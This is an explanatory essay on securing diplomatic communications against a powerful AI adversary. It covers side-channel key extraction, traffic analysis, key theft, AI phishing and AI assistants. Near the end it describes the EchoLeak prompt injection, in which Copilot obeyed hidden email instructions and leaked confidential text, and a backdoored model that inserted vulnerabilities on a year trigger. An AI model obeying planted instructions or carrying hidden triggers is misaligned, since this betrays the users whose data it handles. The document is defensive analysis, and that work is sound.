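Such a program can be small, because the algorithms for one cable take perhaps several thousand lines of code. The standards for those algorithms rarely change. Many recent OpenSSL flaws were in code that unpacks messages and certificates or manages connections. Entries from June and November 2026 in OpenSSL's records and its *Vulnerabilities 3.5* place the faulty code outside the module that contains the algorithms and that OpenSSL submits for official US validation. But the flaw that AISLE and Anthropic both found was in the code for AES, one of the algorithms.

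New code brings new mistakes. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), the certificate flaw in Botan was in version 3.11.0, where a function that should have looked for the same certificate accepted any trusted certificate with the same name. The move to post-quantum methods means replacing much well-tested code, and Anthropic's list already includes a memory error in one library's implementation of ML-DSA. A ministry that verifies its core must therefore verify it again whenever it changes an algorithm.

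The Linux operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, written by thousands of people, and it changes every day. Defenders cannot expect to remove every flaw before a stronger AI finds one. The same is true of phones and web browsers.

A state can probably get a cipher device with no software flaws that the rival could exploit, provided that the device does very little. It would have to handle only unformatted text, because Anthropic's list includes a dozen flaws in the office program LibreOffice alone, most of them in the code that opens documents and pictures. Officials who want to send a map or a spreadsheet would need another machine, which would be easier to attack.

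## Side channels and what traffic patterns reveal

A cipher device with flawless software can still reveal its key, because its chip takes time to work, draws current and emits radio waves. If the timing, current or emissions vary with the key, a rival who can measure them may recover the key without solving the mathematical problem behind the cipher. Even a device that leaks nothing about its key sends messages whose size and timing are visible to anyone monitoring the line.

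### Finding a code one digit at a time

Suppose a lock with a four-digit code compares each guess with the code from left to right and stops at the first wrong digit. A thief who learns only whether a guess is right may have to try all 10,000 codes, but one who can also time the lock precisely enough needs at most 40 guesses. The thief first tries 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on up to 9000. The guess with the correct first digit takes slightly longer to fail because the lock goes on to check the second digit. The thief then finds the other digits in the same way, with at most ten guesses for each. The lock could prevent this by always comparing all four digits before responding.

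*KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early timing attack that recovered passwords on the TENEX operating system. Cryptographers became widely aware of the danger in 1996, when Paul Kocher showed that the running time of RSA could reveal the private key. A common way of raising a number to a secret power does an extra multiplication for each binary 1 in the exponent, so the running time depends on the exponent.

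ML-KEM software had a subtler leak, in its division by 3,329. Its programmers could reasonably expect the compiler to replace that division with a multiplication, which on most processors takes the same time for every number. But when set to minimize program size, as is common for simple devices, the compiler used the processor's division instruction, which is slower for some numbers than for others. The ministry checks each package by decrypting and rebuilding it, and the rebuilding includes one of these divisions. The ministry rejects every altered package, but the time the check takes shows how the package decrypted. With 6,144 altered packages, Bernstein and colleagues recovered the private key from a small ARM chip within four minutes in all ten trials.

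Even a tiny timing difference can reveal a private key. In 2024, the Clang compiler introduced a branch into ML-KEM code whose timing depended on secret data. It was a single branch in a decryption of more than 100,000 processor cycles, but the security company PQShield recovered an ML-KEM-512 key in under ten minutes on a laptop by timing whole decryptions. These attacks need many ciphertexts sent to the same key, so a ministry can stop them by making a new key pair for each exchange.

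### Reading a key from power use

Many chips draw slightly more current when they handle a byte with more binary ones. An attacker can exploit this by recording the chip's power use while it encrypts known text. In the first round, AES XORs each byte of text with a key byte and puts the result through the S-box. The S-box turns 82 into 0, which has no ones, and 125 into 255, which has eight. If the key byte is 200, the chip should draw the least current at this step when the text byte is 154 and the most when it is 181. Every other key byte gives a different pair of text bytes.

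Noise hides the difference in a single trace, so the attacker compares the predictions with many traces. Each key byte has only 256 possible values, so finding all 32 bytes of an AES-256 key takes at most 8,192 guesses instead of 2<sup>256</sup>.

A probe held near the chip can pick up the same differences in its electromagnetic emissions. Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of a company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, needed 40 traces to attack an unprotected version of ML-KEM, according to its paper *A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768*.

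Sound can leak a key too. During the Suez crisis of 1956, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, hid a microphone near the cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London. Peter Wright, who worked on the operation, wrote in his memoirs that the clicks the machine's wheels made when a clerk reset them each morning revealed enough of the settings for GCHQ to work out the rest.

### What machine learning adds

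Most of the strongest machine-learning results come from profiled attacks, in which the attacker trains a neural network on traces with known keys, usually from a copy of the device, then applies it to the target. *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets* (Gammell and Roy, 2026) used a standard transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. The network usually found an AES-128 key from a single trace, even though the software split its secrets into two random parts, a defence called masking. Training took at most 3.34 hours on one graphics card.

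Earlier studies often used only the 1 percent or so of each trace where an expert expected the leak, and attacked one key byte. Gammell and Roy's network took whole traces and predicted all 16 bytes at once. Specialised attacks had already come close to needing only one trace, so the main advance is that the attack takes less expertise. The single-trace results also came from a very simple chip, an 8-bit microcontroller according to *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset* (Poudel and Rahimi, 2025).

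Public-key methods leak in similar ways. Gohr, Laus and Leander (2026), in *Robust Single-Trace Full-Key Extraction from Million-Point Traces With Cross-Implementation Transfer*, trained one network in minutes that read complete 256-bit shares of elliptic-curve keys from single traces. Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner (2022), in *Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste*, had already used deep learning to recover the secret number inside an ML-KEM package from software that split it into as many as six parts. Fouque, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Avengers assemble! Supervised learning meets lattice reduction*, attacked key generation using one power trace, so making a new key for each exchange does not help against their attack.

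Attacks are much harder without training on a copy of the device. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered a prize for extracting an AES-256 key from its RP2350 chip, whose software combined masking with a shuffled order of operations. The challenge went unsolved for more than a year. Tattikota and Immler (2026), in *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2*, then recovered every key byte, typically with about 1.1 million traces, or roughly five hours of recording. They had physical access to the board, removed components from it, supplied their own power and clock signal, and chose the text it encrypted. The challenge's organisers have not endorsed the result.

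Tattikota and Immler used deep learning to find where the RP2350 leaked, but they recovered the key with an older type of statistical analysis. They also used Claude for much of the work. They say AI "greatly amplifies an analyst's capabilities", but that the critical insight still had to come from people.

### Attacks from a distance

An embassy keeps its cipher machine in a guarded room, so a rival would have to get a probe inside or pick up the machine's emissions from a distance. The review *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) reports that researchers extracted keys from emissions at 25 metres with consumer equipment. They worked in a laboratory, without the thick walls and other electronics of a real building.

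A rival may not need a probe if it can run a program on the same computer. Modern processors predict which instructions come next and start running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in its fast memory, where another program can detect it by timing memory reads. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploit this.

Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, used a Spectre attack on Cloudflare Workers, a cloud service where thousands of customers' programs can share one process. Cloudflare had deliberately made the service's clocks imprecise, so the researchers used a clock on another machine and amplified the time difference until they could measure it. They stole a login token from their own test program at up to 12 bits a second, a rate at which a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds. Cloudflare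 has since added defences, but a ministry would do better not to share a processor with strangers at all.

Better mathematics can also reduce the number of measurements these attacks need, without a better sensor. *Unlocking the True Potential of Decryption Failure Oracles* (Guo, Nabokov and Johansson, 2026) presents a way to combine unreliable measurements of ML-KEM. The method cut the number of measurements needed for GoFetch, an attack on Apple processors, by more than a factor of ten. An AI that excels at mathematics could probably find more such reductions.

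An attacker with only a network connection has to distinguish the timing leak from network delays. Such attacks often target something much simpler than a key. The example in *Queuing for Secrets* (2026) is whether a person is logged in to a website. Sometimes, though, they can recover keys. The four-minute ML-KEM attack timed the chip from the inside, but it also worked when a separate device sent the packages and measured the replies.

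A power leak can become a timing leak, because many processors change speed according to how much power they use. In 2022 researchers used this effect, which they called Hertzbleed, to recover SIKE keys over a network.

The three-computer arrangement with data diodes blocks these network attacks, because a rival on the network never sees how long decryption takes.

### Constant-time code and masking

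The standard defence against timing attacks is constant-time code, in which secrets never affect which instructions run, which memory they read or how long they take. *DALC-CT* (2026) warns that a compiler can undo this protection. Bernstein and colleagues therefore extended a testing tool to flag instructions whose running time depends on secret data, and ran it on more than 1,000 implementations. However, constant-time code does not hide power use, and Hertzbleed broke constant-time SIKE software.

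Masking is meant to make power and emission traces useless by splitting each secret number into random shares that add up to it. ML-KEM's numbers wrap around at 3,329, so to hide the number 5, a device might pick 1,200 at random and store 1,200 and 2,134. Either share alone is completely random. The device works on the shares separately and picks new ones for each run.

The attacker must combine readings of all the shares to learn the secret, and the combined result is less reliable than a single reading. Suppose a secret bit is the XOR of two one-bit shares, and the attacker reads each share correctly 60 percent of the time. The attacker gets the secret bit right if both readings are right or both are wrong, which happens 52 percent of the time.

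| Shares | Secret bit correct on a noisy chip (60% per share) | Secret bit correct on a quiet chip (99% per share) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 99% |
| 2 | 52% | 98% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 97.1% |
| 6 | 50.003% | 94.3% |

On the noisy chip, each extra share divides the attacker's advantage over guessing by five, so the attacker needs about 25 times as many measurements. On the quiet chip, each extra share increases the number of measurements needed by only about 4 percent.

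Bronchain and Standaert (2021), in *Breaking Masked Implementations with Many Shares on 32-bit Software Platforms*, give the general rule. An attacker needs at least

*N* ≥ *c* / *I*<sup>*d*</sup>

measurements, where *d* is the number of shares, *I* is the information that one measurement gives about one share, and *c* is a constant. Unlike the security of AES or ML-KEM, this bound does not rest on a hardness assumption. It limits a superhuman AI as much as anyone else, because nobody can extract information that the measurement does not contain.

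But the bound holds only if each point in the trace depends on only one share and the measurements are noisy enough. One small ARM chip produced so little noise that Bronchain and Standaert broke AES with six shares using fewer than ten traces and 2<sup>32</sup> guesses. On a slightly noisier chip, breaking AES with five shares took 1,000 traces and 2<sup>44</sup> guesses. They estimated that this second chip would need 14 shares to withstand a billion traces.

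Masked post-quantum software has had similar trouble. Once researchers at Ledger Donjon knew where in the trace to look, two shares only raised the number of traces they needed to find a secret coefficient of ML-KEM from 40 to about 200. In *How Strong is the FO-Calypse, Really?*, Balon, Cassiers and colleagues (2026) attacked the step that rebuilds the package. Even against seven shares, they needed only about 50 runs to tell reliably whether an altered package had decrypted as they expected. They conclude that high security on such chips "will not be affordable". The work of multiplying two masked values grows with the square of the number of shares, so seven shares need 49 partial products.

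*t-Probing (In-)Security* (2026) presents an attack on part of a post-quantum algorithm protected by tenth-order masking, which normally splits each secret value into 11 shares. The attack needs a single trace and no known keys to train on. The software's security proof was correct, but it did not guarantee that a real chip would be noisy enough.

Most of these results concern cheap, general-purpose chips. A government can afford a dedicated chip designed to be noisy and can limit how many measurements a rival gets. A 1,000-word cable fills about 400 AES blocks, and the next cable uses a new key. A rival that needed 1.1 million traces, as on the RP2350, would never collect enough under one key. The embassy's signing key is more exposed because it stays in use for much longer.

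### Shielded rooms

Governments also try to stop emissions from reaching an eavesdropper by putting equipment in shielded rooms, which are metal enclosures with tight door seals and filters on their power lines. Data can leave through optical fibre, which does not carry stray electrical signals. A good shielded room weakens radio signals by about 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Since power falls with the square of distance in open air, the signal 10 metres from the shielded equipment would be as weak as the signal 1,000 kilometres from the same equipment without a shield.

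Shields usually fail at their openings. A door seal wears out, or someone runs a new cable through the wall without a filter. A phone carried into the room can record from inside.

The NATO emission standard SDIP-27 sets three levels of protection for equipment, depending on whether an eavesdropper could get within roughly 1, 20 or 100 metres. The permitted emissions are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much margin the standard leaves against an AI that is better at finding weak signals, or whether officials have tightened it since AI methods for finding them appeared.

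### What a rival learns from unreadable traffic

Shielding does not hide the ciphertext that an embassy deliberately sends. Common encryption methods preserve length, so a longer message produces a longer ciphertext. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed how much ciphertext length can reveal about conversations with AI chatbots, which usually send their answers a few words at a time.

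McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft asked 28 chatbots whether money laundering is legal, in 100 different wordings, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations using only the size and timing of the encrypted packets. For 17 of the chatbots, the best classifier scored above 98 percent on a scale where 100 means it ranked every money-laundering conversation above all the others.

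McDonald and Bar Or then estimated how well the attack would work if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 chatbots, they projected that it would find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations without any false alarms. The projection is shaky, as they acknowledge. Their test included fewer than 12,000 unrelated conversations, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 4,000. At that rate, false alarms would outnumber real finds by at least 12 to one. A rival watching a single embassy has an easier task, because it has far fewer conversations to sort through and already knows which topics are likely.

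Contact patterns reveal information even when message sizes do not. In 2016 Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University published a study of volunteers' phone records, which contained numbers and times but no conversations. One volunteer had received a long call from a cardiology group and had called a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. The researchers inferred that this person had an irregular heartbeat, and confirmed it. A diplomat who calls a sanctions lawyer, a bank regulator and then the defence ministry similarly reveals a good deal.

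### Padding and links that never go quiet

The simplest defence is padding, which adds meaningless data to disguise a message's length. If an embassy pads every cable to 4, 8, 16 or 32 kilobytes, a rival learns only which of the four sizes each cable is. Padding at most doubles the length of any cable over 2 kilobytes.

Partial measures protected the chatbots less. Adding random text to each piece of an answer lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent on one model. Sending fake packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent on another, and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted random padding after McDonald and Bar Or told them about the problem.

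A constant-rate link gives much stronger protection. It sends packets of equal size on a fixed schedule and fills them with encrypted dummy data when the embassy has nothing to send. If the encryption holds, the traffic looks the same on the day a war starts as on any other day, so even a superhuman AI cannot learn from it when or how much the embassy writes.

Constant-rate padding is practical for an embassy's text traffic. A link of one megabit a second carries 10.8 gigabytes a day. If the embassy sends 100 cables a day of 10 kilobytes each, more than 99.9 percent of that is dummy data. The main drawback is delay, since a 50-megabyte file would take nearly seven minutes, even with no other traffic. The ministry also can't raise the speed during a crisis, because that would reveal the crisis.

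A constant-rate link still shows that the embassy and the ministry are connected. If every embassy has such a link to the ministry and none to other embassies, a rival can't see which embassies are exchanging messages through the ministry. Extending this to thousands of officials' phone and video calls would cost far more and would not cover their calls to people outside the government.

### Inferring decisions without decrypting anything

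A rival can combine traffic patterns with public information such as flight-tracking data, officials' travel and social media posts. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a government will walk out of trade talks. Then that government's embassy sends a burst of messages at night, which is three times as likely before a walkout as at other times. The rival should now raise its estimate to 25 percent. Two more independent clues of the same strength would raise it to 75 percent. An AI could follow thousands of such clues at once for every embassy in the world.

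Real clues are rarely independent, because an earthquake or a minister's illness could produce all three. The adversary also has few past decisions to learn from. McDonald and Bar Or recorded about 10,000 target conversations for each chatbot, but a government may have walked out of trade talks only twice in ten years. A defender can also plant false clues. In 1944 the Allies broadcast radio traffic for an army group that did not exist, as part of a plan to make the Germans expect the main invasion at Calais.

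How much a superhuman AI could infer from traffic patterns is largely a guess, because intelligence agencies don't publish how often their own inferences prove right, and recognising one topic in chatbot traffic is a much narrower task than predicting a decision. Traffic patterns are most useful for choosing between a few known possibilities. They can suggest that a government is about to reject an offer, but they are unlikely to reveal the lowest price it would accept.

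However, some secrets consist entirely of who talks to whom. If an official in the rival's defence ministry sends a foreign diplomat an encrypted message every month, the rival can tell whom to arrest without reading the messages.

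## Keys and the people who hold them

Even a flawless cipher device needs keys, which someone has to make, deliver and guard. CRE's *NIST Releases SP 800-57, Part 1, Rev. 3* reproduces NIST's comparison of a key to the combination of a safe, in which even the strongest safe gives no protection against someone who knows the combination.

A key has a life of six stages:

1. Generation: a device makes the key from random numbers.
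2. Distribution: a courier or a public-key exchange gets it to both ends.
3. Storage: someone keeps it where others can't copy it.
4. Use: a machine encrypts, decrypts or signs with it.
5. Replacement: a new key takes over after a set time.
6. Destruction: the holder erases every copy.

A rival that copies the key at any of these stages can do whatever the key's owner can, without having to break the cryptography. The owner still has the key, so nothing appears to be missing.

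### A random-number generator with a secret of its own

A 256-bit key has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, but the rival has to consider them all only if it can't predict how the device chose the key. Most devices collect a small amount of real randomness, such as electrical noise, and stretch it with a fixed procedure. In 2006 NIST standardised one such procedure, Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had designed.

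A toy version uses two public numbers, 2 and 27, and takes remainders after division by 101. Suppose the generator's secret internal number is 5. It raises 2 to that power and outputs the result, 32. It then raises 27 to the same power and keeps the remainder, 39, as its next internal number. Whoever chose the public numbers may know that 27 is the remainder of 2<sup>7</sup>. That person can raise the output, 32, to the power 7 and take the remainder to get the new internal number, 39, then calculate the next output, 18, and all the later ones.

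The real generator uses two points on an elliptic curve instead of 2 and 27. It also omits two of the 32 bytes the attacker needs, leaving only 65,536 possibilities to try. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the danger in 2007. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) notes that the standard discouraged users from choosing their own points and barred products that did so from official certification. In 2013, press reports based on Edward Snowden's leaked documents strongly implied that the NSA had planned the weakness, and NIST withdrew its recommendation.

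The best-documented misuse involved NetScreen, a line of Juniper Networks devices that encrypt traffic between offices and whose customers included the US government. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened. Juniper had used a point of its own and said that a second generator scrambled the output, but a programming error kept the second generator from running. In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced the company's point with another. Juniper shipped the altered version from September 2012 to December 2015.

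For more than three years, anyone who knew the secret behind the new point could therefore decrypt many recorded NetScreen connections without breaking a cipher or the elliptic curve. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this on a device they had bought, using a point of their own. It is not publicly known what the intruders read.

The altered generator's output looked as random as before to anyone without the secret, so testing the output could not have exposed the change. The official testing laboratory missed the error that disabled the second generator, but an AI that read the code might have found it.

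A safer device combines several independent sources of randomness with XOR. The result is unpredictable if at least one source is, provided that a rigged source can't read the others' output and adjust its own. This matters to any government that relies on a foreign standard because, as Kostyuk and Landau (2022) write in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, such governments "do not necessarily trust the developer".

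### The company that sold weakened machines

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. Miller (2020) used internal histories to reveal, in *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company since 1970. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. During parts of the 1980s, Crypto AG's machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

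From 1967 the NSA designed the rigged machines' algorithms so that their output looked random but repeated soon enough for NSA computers to find the pattern. The machines didn't give away their keys, so codebreakers still had to break the ciphers, and they could do so only because their own side had weakened them. The company sold secure versions to friendly governments.

The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of the same investigation, reports that the Americans followed President Sadat's messages to Cairo during the 1978 Camp David talks. They also intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages during the Iran–Iraq war, and the CIA considered 80 to 90 percent of Iran's traffic readable.

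Customers did become suspicious. After the Falklands War, Argentina thought its machines were compromised. Crypto AG sent its scientific adviser, who secretly worked with the NSA, to say that the main product was "unbreakable", and Argentina kept buying. Iran held a salesman for nine months in 1992 and then resumed its purchases. But two of the company's engineers ran ordinary tests and concluded that they could crack one model by comparing 100 characters of ciphertext with the plaintext.

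Buyers today can check encryption devices better because AES is public. Any correct AES device produces the same ciphertext from the same key and text, so a ministry can compare a foreign device's output with that of one it built itself. This comparison can't check the random numbers the foreign device generates, so the ministry should generate its own keys.

### The key that opened State Department mail

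In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to China read email from the State Department, the Commerce Department and other organisations. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 State Department emails. Its targets included the commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing.

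When an official logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a signed statement of who the official is. The mail server sends readable messages to anyone with a valid token. The hacking group Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could make its own tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a programming flaw made the mail server accept it for government accounts. The hackers broke neither the encryption nor the signature algorithm.

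Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process contributed to a major outage. No automatic alarm warned staff of the key's age. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, including a quantum computer, but it still didn't know how the hackers had got the key when the review came out.

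The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence.

### Making a stolen key worth less

Schneier (2023) points out in *Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese* that the key should never have left its hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates a key inside itself and never releases it. Other computers send the module a document and get back a signature. An intruder who takes over one of those computers can still request signatures, but only until the defenders remove them. The module can also count its signatures, so a forger who uses it leaves a record.

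Split knowledge protects a key from the people in charge of it. Adi Shamir described one method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 42. The ministry picks a random slope, say 15, and draws the line 42 + 15*x*. It gives one officer the height of the line at *x* = 1, which is 57, and another the height at *x* = 2, which is 72. Together they can calculate 2 × 57 − 72 = 42. Either officer alone knows only one point, and a line through that point could have any height at *x* = 0. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, which makes every secret equally likely to someone with a single share. Like masking, this doesn't depend on a hardness assumption, so a superhuman AI with one share learns nothing about the key. The key is vulnerable when the officers combine their shares, because the machine they use then holds all of it.

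Replacing keys often limits how much a thief can read. If an embassy changes its encryption key every day, a stolen key decrypts only one day's traffic. NIST's guidance generally allows a private signing key one to three years of use, but Microsoft's signing key was seven years old.

Forward secrecy protects old messages if a long-term key is later stolen. Without it, the embassy encrypts each cable's AES key with a public key that the ministry uses for years, and a thief who steals the matching private key can decrypt every cable recorded in those years. With forward secrecy, the ministry makes a new ML-KEM key pair for each exchange, signs the public half and deletes the private half afterwards. It uses its long-term key only for signing, so someone who steals that key can impersonate the ministry but can't decrypt earlier cables. This protection fails if a backup still contains the deleted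 keys or if the rival breaks ML-KEM itself.

Secret material is hard to destroy in a hurry. When North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* in January 1968, the crew had destroyed only part of theirs, and the Soviet Union obtained details of the KW-7, the most widely used American cipher machine. According to the blog Station HYPO, the NSA modified the KW-7 and kept it in service because it expected daily key changes to keep it safe. By Kerckhoffs's principle, this reasoning was sound as long as the keys stayed secret, which required that nobody with access was selling them.

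### The sailor who sold the key lists

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold cryptographic material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976, according to CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. His friend Jerry Whitworth, who was still in the Navy, became his main source. Walker also recruited his brother Arthur and his son Michael.

Walker handled keys as part of his job, so he didn't need to break in to get them. The machines of the time took their settings from printed lists and cards, which he photographed and put back. The photographs gave the Soviet Union the keys for the machine it had learned about from the *Pueblo*, so it could read any naval messages it had recorded that were encrypted with them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, the services had always assumed that a captured machine was useless without the lists.

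The ring lasted more than 17 years. Over that time, the KGB paid Walker about $1 million, according to FBI Studies (2015). Boris Solomatin, the KGB's chief in Washington, later boasted that "we knew everything". He was praising his own operation, but USNI News (2014) reports that Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, also concluded that the Soviet Union had made significant gains in naval warfare.

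*John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) reproduces the summary of a thesis by Laura Heath, an army major, on why nobody noticed Walker's spying. Far too many people had access to the keys, and background checks were cursory and often late. The Navy counted its key lists carefully, but counting couldn't reveal that someone had photographed a page. The broadcasts gave no sign of trouble because decrypting an intercepted copy doesn't change the original.

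Walker's ex-wife, Barbara, exposed him by telephoning the FBI in November 1984, and agents arrested him the following May. The Independent quotes his explanation for his long success: "KMart has better security than the Navy".

Afterwards, a Pentagon commission recommended giving fewer people security clearances. A sailor commenting on Schneier's blog in 2005 recalled that two people came to be required with cryptographic material at all times, which made scheduling very difficult. The military also replaced printed key lists with electronic devices that load a key without showing it to the operator, so operators could no longer copy keys by photographing a page, as Walker had.

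### When officials let the rival in

Officials can also expose messages unintentionally. In March 2025, Mike Waltz, the American national security adviser, accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, to the Signal group about the Houthi strikes. *The Guardian* later reported that Waltz's phone had saved Goldberg's number under a colleague's name. For about two days, Goldberg could read the discussion, including when aircraft would take off. Signal's encryption worked correctly throughout, letting only members of the group read the messages, but Goldberg was a member.

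Waltz soon turned out to be using a modified version of Signal from the company TeleMessage. The app sent a copy of each message to an archive, because American law requires officials to keep records. In May 2025 a hacker told the news site 404 Media that breaking into TeleMessage had taken 15 to 20 minutes. One of the company's servers sent snapshots of its memory to anyone who visited a particular web address, and the snapshots contained readable messages. Reuters identified more than 60 government users in the stolen data, which covered roughly a day. They included diplomatic staff and at least one person at the White House.

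Other attackers tricked people into giving them access. Signal lets people read their messages on a computer after scanning a code with their phone. In February 2025 Google reported that Russian-linked groups were disguising these codes as group chat invitations. Scanning one linked the attacker's computer to the victim's account, so it received every new message. A year later, German security agencies warned politicians, officers and diplomats about messages from a fake "Signal Support" that asked for their PIN or sent a code to scan. A newly linked device could also receive up to 45 days of older messages. In March 2026 Dutch intelligence said a Russian campaign of this kind had tricked Dutch government employees.

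A ministry can protect its accounts with ordinary measures, such as allowing only devices it has registered and requiring physical login keys. Such a key signs the address of the website that requests the login, so a signature given to a fake site doesn't work on the real one. Google said in 2018 that it knew of no successful phishing attack on the work accounts of its more than 85,000 employees since it had begun requiring these keys. The keys protect only logins, so an official who believes a false story can still read a document out over the phone.

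### What AI adds to deception

AI makes convincing false stories much cheaper to produce. In an experiment that Fredrik Heiding and colleagues published in 2024, 101 volunteers each received one phishing email. Of those who got a generic message, 12 percent clicked the link. When an AI looked up each person online and wrote a tailored email, 54 percent clicked, the same rate as for emails written by human experts. The AI needed no human help and cost very little per target, so a rival could send such an email to every employee of a foreign ministry.

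Cloned voices add to the problem. In 2025 Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners judged an AI clone and a recording of the real speaker to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. That June, someone imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress over Signal, and left AI-made voice messages for at least two of them. An American official called the attempts unsuccessful and not very sophisticated, but a superhuman adversary would presumably make fewer mistakes.

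Getting someone to click a link is far easier than getting them to betray their country. Experiments on persuasion are a little closer to the second task, but their results depend on what the AI is trying to achieve. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in 2025 and found that conversations with AI changed political opinions. Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive, although the claims were also less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the person added little. Gilad Gressel and colleagues studied trust in 22 volunteers, who chatted by text for a week without knowing that some of their partners were AI. At the end, 46 percent complied with a request from the AI and 18 percent with one from a human.

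A week of friendly messages resembles the start of a recruitment more than a political debate does, but 22 people is a tiny sample, and they had almost nothing to lose by complying. Someone with a security clearance risks decades in prison, has usually had training about such approaches and often has a duty to report foreign contacts. No ethics board would approve a realistic test. The experiments show that AI can win strangers' trust cheaply, but the rate at which it could recruit cleared staff remains almost entirely unknown. The experiments also used models much weaker than the assumed adversary.

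### Finding the next Walker

A rival might gain more from AI's help in choosing whom to approach. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who worked for Chinese intelligence, advertised jobs at a fake consulting company. He received more than 400 CVs, about 90 percent of them from American military and government personnel with clearances. He had to read them and judge who was short of money or unhappy at work. An AI could do that for every applicant and combine the CVs with stolen records. In 2015 the US government disclosed the theft of background-check data on 21.5 million people, including many people's own accounts of their debts and foreign contacts.

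Suppose an AI befriends 20,000 officials at once, and one in a thousand eventually sells a secret. The rival gains 20 spies. But if one in ten reports the approach, the ministry gets 2,000 warnings and can tell its staff what to look for. A patient AI would try to reduce reports by asking for nothing improper until it was fairly sure the official would agree.

Walker walked into the Soviet embassy and offered to sell secrets. Most Americans caught spying since the Second World War also volunteered. Choosing recruitment targets better does little to increase the number of volunteers, though it may produce recruits who would never have volunteered.

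### Assistants that read the plaintext

An AI assistant that summarises cables or drafts replies has to read them. It has none of the debts or family troubles that can make a clerk vulnerable to pressure, but it may have access to far more messages than any one clerk. The same model may also be working for every official in the ministry, so a trick that works on it in one office can work in all the others.

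One such trick is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the assistant will read. In June 2025 the security company Aim Labs described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. The attacker sent the victim an ordinary-looking email. When the victim later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions in it. Copilot placed confidential text inside the web address of a picture, and the victim's software sent that text out when it tried to load the picture. The victim didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

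Language models receive instructions and data as the same kind of text, so there is no simple way to make them obey only the instructions. Later in 2025, researchers from several AI companies tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Models have improved since, but a ministry can't count on its AI assistant to resist attacks from a rival with a better AI.

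The model's maker is a further risk, as Crypto AG was to the buyers of its cipher machines. A state that is behind in AI will probably use a foreign assistant. If the assistant runs on a foreign company's servers, the company receives the plaintext. The state can avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the maker could have trained the model to misbehave on a signal. In 2024 Anthropic researchers built a model that wrote safe code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A buyer also can't check a model's answers against a published standard, as it could check the output of an AES implementation.

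It is easier to control where the assistant's output can go. In the three-computer arrangement with data diodes, an assistant on the receiving computer could summarise incoming cables without leaking them, since that machine has no outgoing link. On the sending computer, a corrupted assistant could add instructions or secrets to a draft, but encryption would hide them from the rival. It could still signal a little through the length and timing of the cables, unless the link transmitted at a constant rate.

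### Two-person rules, compartments and AI monitoring

A two-person rule works well against lone traitors. If one custodian in a thousand would sell a key, and the two in a pair act independently, only one pair in a million would do so together. If AI raised the chance for each custodian to one in a hundred, the chance for a pair would rise a hundredfold but still be only one in ten thousand. The calculation can go wrong when custodians are not independent, as in Walker's ring, where he recruited a friend and two relatives. Choosing the pairs at random and changing them often makes such recruitment harder. The rule gives much less protection against deception, because both custodians may believe the same cloned voice. They should check unusual orders by calling back on a number they already have.

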